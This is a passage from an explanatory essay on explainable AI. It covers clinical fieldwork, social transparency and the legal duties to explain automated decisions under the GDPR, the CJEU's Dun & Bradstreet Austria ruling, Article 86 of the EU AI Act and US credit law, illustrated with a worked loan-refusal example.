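The developers had expected to need tools like SHAP and were surprised that a graph of the model's output satisfied the clinicians. Several realised they had assumed that the clinicians, like them, wanted to know what patterns the model had found. Tim Miller had warned about this mistake, and the team corrected it by watching people work, without using a theory of explanation.

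Sporsem and colleagues describe the graph as evaluative AI, although it supports a single estimate rather than setting out the evidence for several diagnoses. They compare it with the marks on the CT scans in Lebovitz's study. But the mammography tool also marked places to look, and the radiologists mostly ignored them, so pointing to the relevant evidence is evidently not always enough.

It is unknown whether the graph helped anyone reach a better diagnosis. Clinicians can usually diagnose the disorder with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old, and the hospital allowed the team to show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The graph showed when the estimated risk rose but not why. The model might have reacted to something other than the fist, and Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may come to believe it reasons as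 they do. Two of the paper's authors were also informants, and one may profit if the system is sold.

### Explanation as joint work

At the clinic, the researchers saw one clinician persuade two colleagues that an infant showed signs of the disorder. She played them a ten-second clip. They looked doubtful, so she played it again, pointing and making a questioning sound. After the third time, both said they saw it, although nobody had described in words what they were seeing.

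In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue that explainable AI has treated the listener as too passive. In their theory, the two sides construct an explanation together. The explainer monitors how well the listener is following and adjusts the help, while the listener guides the explainer with questions, nods and puzzled looks. Tim Miller had also called explanation social, but he mostly described how an explainer should adapt to a listener. Rohlfing and colleagues argue that the listener also helps determine what is explained.

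Unlike a refusal letter, a face-to-face conversation would let a loan officer mention the debts, notice that the applicant looks puzzled, and discover that they had already repaid one of the loans. The lender could then correct its records as well as inform the applicant.

The theory suits colleagues who want to reach the right diagnosis together. A lender and a refused applicant have partly opposed interests, and the lender holds nearly all the information. They could agree on an account mainly because the applicant has no way to challenge it.

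### Showing what colleagues did

Some of what a user needs to know about a recommendation lies outside the model. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, object that the field has concentrated on algorithms, although people use AI systems within organisations. They propose *social transparency*, in which the system's output comes with a record of who did what with it, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) adds that such a record can accompany a recommendation from any model, including a black box, because adding it doesn't require changing the model.

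Suppose an officer sees our applicant's score of 18 and a note from March about someone with the same score. A senior colleague approved that person because they had just moved from one permanent job to another, and the formula counts only years in the current job. No feature attribution could have given the officer this information. If the lender also recorded that the borrower has repaid on time since then, the officer would have a little evidence about when to doubt the score.

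Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 users and builders of AI systems about social transparency, using the example of an imagined tool that recommends prices to salespeople. They concluded that social transparency could help people judge how far to trust AI, make better decisions and act together as an organisation. Nobody in the study had used the tool at work, so these conclusions rest on expectations.

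A record of colleagues' decisions can also mislead. Kaur's participants trusted SHAP partly because other people used it, and a junior officer might copy a senior officer's overrides for the same reason. If senior officers tend to make exceptions for applicants who resemble them, junior officers would pick up that habit from the record.

Colleagues can mean different things by an explanation even when they share a rule. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites 22 interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The BBC had written transparency and explainability into its policies, but teams interpreted and applied them differently.

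### What people want and what helps them

The explanations people want do not reliably improve their work. The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey ranked explanations first among their demands, and most of Moshkovitz's respondents found them useful. But in Haag's meta-analysis, adding explanations to AI advice barely improved decisions.

Part of this conflict arises because the studies covered different users and different uses of explanations. More than half of Moshkovitz's respondents wanted explanations for understanding data or debugging models, and Haag measured neither use. A tool can help an engineer find a faulty input without helping a loan officer. The rest of the conflict is real, because Kaur's data scientists were confident about charts they had misread, and people who make that mistake will report a benefit they did not get.

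Fieldwork is better at revealing needs that nobody would mention in a survey or think to build into an experiment. The Trondheim clinicians could not say what they wanted until they disagreed with a prediction about a particular child. An experimenter could now test the graph those clinicians liked with many more clinicians, using the cases of many more infants whose later diagnosis is known, and show half of the clinicians only the overall estimate.

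The people affected by the decisions barely appear in any of these studies. Bhatt's interviewees worked for or advised organisations that use AI, IBM's designers spoke for their users, and both hospital studies followed clinicians rather than patients or parents. Loan applicants may not want the same things from an explanation as these professionals, because they have much less power to act on it. A radiologist can look at the scan again and an officer can override a score, but a refused applicant has to persuade someone else to reconsider. To learn what helps applicants, researchers could follow a group of them for a year after a refusal and record what they understood of the lender's reasons, what they changed, and whether the lender approved their next application.

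## Legal rulings: what counts as explaining an automated decision

If a lender won't reconsider a refusal, the applicant may still have legal options. Legislators, regulators and judges have had to decide what organisations owe the people they refuse, so their rules are evidence of what institutions accept as an explanation.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions in four articles:

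- Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains someone's data, either from that person or from elsewhere. If it will make automated decisions, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, including after a decision.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can demand that a human steps in, give their own view and contest the decision.

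The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital states that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help judges interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of particular decisions. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached one decision. They inferred that Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover only the first kind of explanation, because Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain and Article 15 uses the same words. On this reading, the lender would only have to tell our applicant that it scores income, years in the job and debts.

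Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. They concluded that Articles 13 to 15 do provide a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They doubted that the general account and the particular one can be separated. In our example, anyone who knows the short formula and the applicant's three numbers can work out why the score was 18.

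### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, largely settled this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy.

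Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this information did not allow CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the company sent nothing more. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had done enough, and CK challenged that refusal in court.

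There were also signs that the company's account was untrue. The information it had sent CK suggested very good credit standing, but its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Vienna court hearing the new case asked an expert what CK needed to know. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

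### What the judges required

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. This is close to Selbst and Powles's conclusion, and the judges reached it in a similar way. They compared translations of "meaningful", such as the Dutch word for "useful" and the Romanian word for "relevant", and treated the different senses as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it.

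An organisation must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release on the case, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the organisation used that data.

The judges ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Citing official guidelines, they added that an organisation does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. But it cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. A lender using our 5,000-term formula would have to send something clearer than the formula. The three-term formula might be enough if the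 lender explained it, since the judgment refers to a "complex" formula.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in 2017. A single counterfactual would probably not meet the judges' other requirement, though. If the lender tells our applicant only that debts of 7,500 euros would have led to approval, the applicant does not learn that the lender also used their income and years in the job.

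The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one with equal weighting, the company must explain the difference. It is less clear how CK could verify the new account. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so. The judges confirmed that she may check her personal data, but their answer did not give her a right to what she would need to test the explanation.

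The duty to explain fell on the credit-scoring company, although it was the phone company that had refused the contract. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this was because the credit assessment itself counted as an automated decision. Otherwise, the phone company could have attributed the refusal to the score, and the scoring company could have said it had made no decision.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

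Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. An organisation that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might contain.

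If a model is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, the owner may therefore have to let an official inspect it, even if the applicant never can. This could also help detect false explanations, since the official can compare what the company told the applicant with what its software does.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rules on automated decisions may not apply if a loan officer makes a real decision with the score as one consideration. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems by risk, covers such cases. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation if three conditions hold:

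- An organisation made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system of a listed type.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Partly for this reason, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the article will have limited practical impact beside the GDPR.

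Loan applicants will also have to wait for the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Its start date remains 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For credit scoring and the other listed uses, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk.

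Even then, many applicants may have no claim. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private lender that installs a scoring program in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

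US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just reply that the applicant's score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for this rule, publishes its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". But it must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

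The CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a score. A lender can choose the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The table shows both methods for our applicant, with invented averages.

| | Our applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
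| Points for income | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Points for years in the job | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Points for debts | −8 | −8.8 | −4.8 |
| Total | 18 | 20.2 | 24.2 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, our applicant is 2 points behind on years in the job, 1 point behind on income and slightly ahead on debts. Compared with all applicants, they are 3.2 points behind on debts, 3 points behind on income and level on years in the job. The lender could therefore give either years in the job or debts as the main reason, and both answers would comply.

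These requirements have survived a recent change of policy. In May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them a 2022 circular warning lenders that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for a refusal. The withdrawal did not change the underlying rule. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026 still includes the sample refusal notice, with a part for the principal reasons.

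### One refusal, three letters

Suppose the lender uses the short formula. If the software refuses the loan by itself, a letter that follows the CJEU's ruling might read:

> Our software refused your application. It used your income (€40,000), your time in your job (3 years) and your debts (€10,000). Income and time in the job raise the score, and debts lower it. You scored 18 and needed 20. An income of €44,000, a fourth year in your job or debts of €7,500 would have been enough. You can contest the decision, give us your view and ask a member of staff to review your case.

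If an officer made the decision, a letter under Article 86 might read:

> A program gave your application a score of 18, and we normally require 20. A loan officer considered this score and your file. She refused the loan mainly because you have been in your job for only three years and already owe €10,000.

A US lender that compared the applicant with people who just passed could write much less:

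> We refused your application for these principal reasons: length of employment; income.

The second letter is the most speculative, because the right it is based on has no practical effect yet. The third doesn't tell the applicant how much the two factors mattered or what would have been enough.

However, the short letter is easier to get right. Suppose the lender switches to the neural network and relies on LIME for its advice about debts. The sentence about €7,500 would then be false, because the network requires debts of €6,000. The letter would no longer describe what the lender "actually applied". A US letter that gave "debts" as a reason could still be accurate, because it mentions no amount.

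### Comparison with the definitions

The CJEU's standard resembles Miller's definition of interpretability, since the person must be able to understand what caused the decision. Neither the CJEU nor the CFPB requires an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. A lender may use a neural network if it can truthfully describe what the network did with the applicant's data. The American rule would exclude the false explanations that worry Rudin, which are based on a simplified copy of the model and include a factor the original never used.

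Lenders do not have to show that their factors are sensible. The rule about the age of a car is explicit that the lender must name the factor but need not defend it. In Miller's terms, each of the three letters explains the refusal without justifying it.

Both methods in the CFPB's interpretation are contrastive. They compare the refused applicant with a group and pick out the differences, much as Peter Lipton recommended. But the lender chooses the group, and our applicant may have been thinking of the woman with debts of 5,000 euros. The counterfactuals in the first letter compare refusal with approval, which suits someone who plans to reapply, but they don't answer a question about that woman either. In the EU, her finances are also personal data that the lender could not simply disclose.

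### The assumptions behind reasons and counterfactuals

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise both kinds of explanation in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Both leave out all but a few factors and are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Our applicant might take a better-paid job to reach an income of 44,000 euros, but this would reset their years in the job to zero and lower their score to 22 + 0 − 8 = 14. The letter was correct about the formula, but its advice was bad because changing jobs affects both income and time in the job.

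Another assumption is that the factors matter only for this decision. An applicant who repays 2,500 euros with money set aside for rent may get the loan but then be unable to keep the flat. The lender knows nothing about the rent, so it cannot tell which change would be least burdensome for this person.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the explanation assumes a stable model. If the lender retrains its software while the applicant is repaying debts, the suggested change may no longer be enough. The model should also be monotonic, meaning that improving a factor such as income never lowers the score. Otherwise someone who was told to earn 44,000 euros and then earns 50,000 could be refused again. Finally, the explanation assumes only two outcomes, although a lender may also approve a loan at a high interest rate.

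Trying to fix these problems creates others. To give advice that fits someone's life, the lender would have to learn much more about them or guess what they value. Whoever selects the reasons also has power over the applicant, as the two methods in the table show. More helpful explanations also reveal more of the model. The first letter above reveals our lender's entire formula. The applicant was 2 points short, and 4,000 euros more income, one more year in the job or 2,500 euros less debt would each have made up the difference. A reader who guesses that the score is a weighted sum, with money counted in thousands of euros, can divide 2 by 4, 1 and 2.5 to get the weights 0.5, 2 and 0.8.

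This makes the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets more important, because a lender may object to disclosing several counterfactuals or to disclosing its formula. A court would then have to decide how many counterfactuals the applicant needs.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

According to a manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. That is plausible when the lender has made a factual mistake. If our applicant has already repaid part of the debt, the first letter shows them that the lender used the wrong figure and that the correct one might have changed the result. The American letter does not mention debts, so it would not alert them to the mistake.

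An explanation is less useful to someone who accepts the facts but thinks the formula is unfair. A person who suspects discrimination needs to know how the lender treated other people, and a single letter cannot show that.

Rulings are also poor evidence of what people understand, since a court could approve a letter that many recipients misread. The CJEU interpreted the GDPR by its wording, context and purposes, as judges are supposed to. Experiments are needed to find out whether refused applicants understand a particular letter, and those on counterfactuals found that people liked them more than they learned from them.

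A right to contest an automated decision can be hard to use. In CK's case, which concerned a phone contract for €10 a month, an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, but because it interprets the law without deciding the dispute, the Vienna court still had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.
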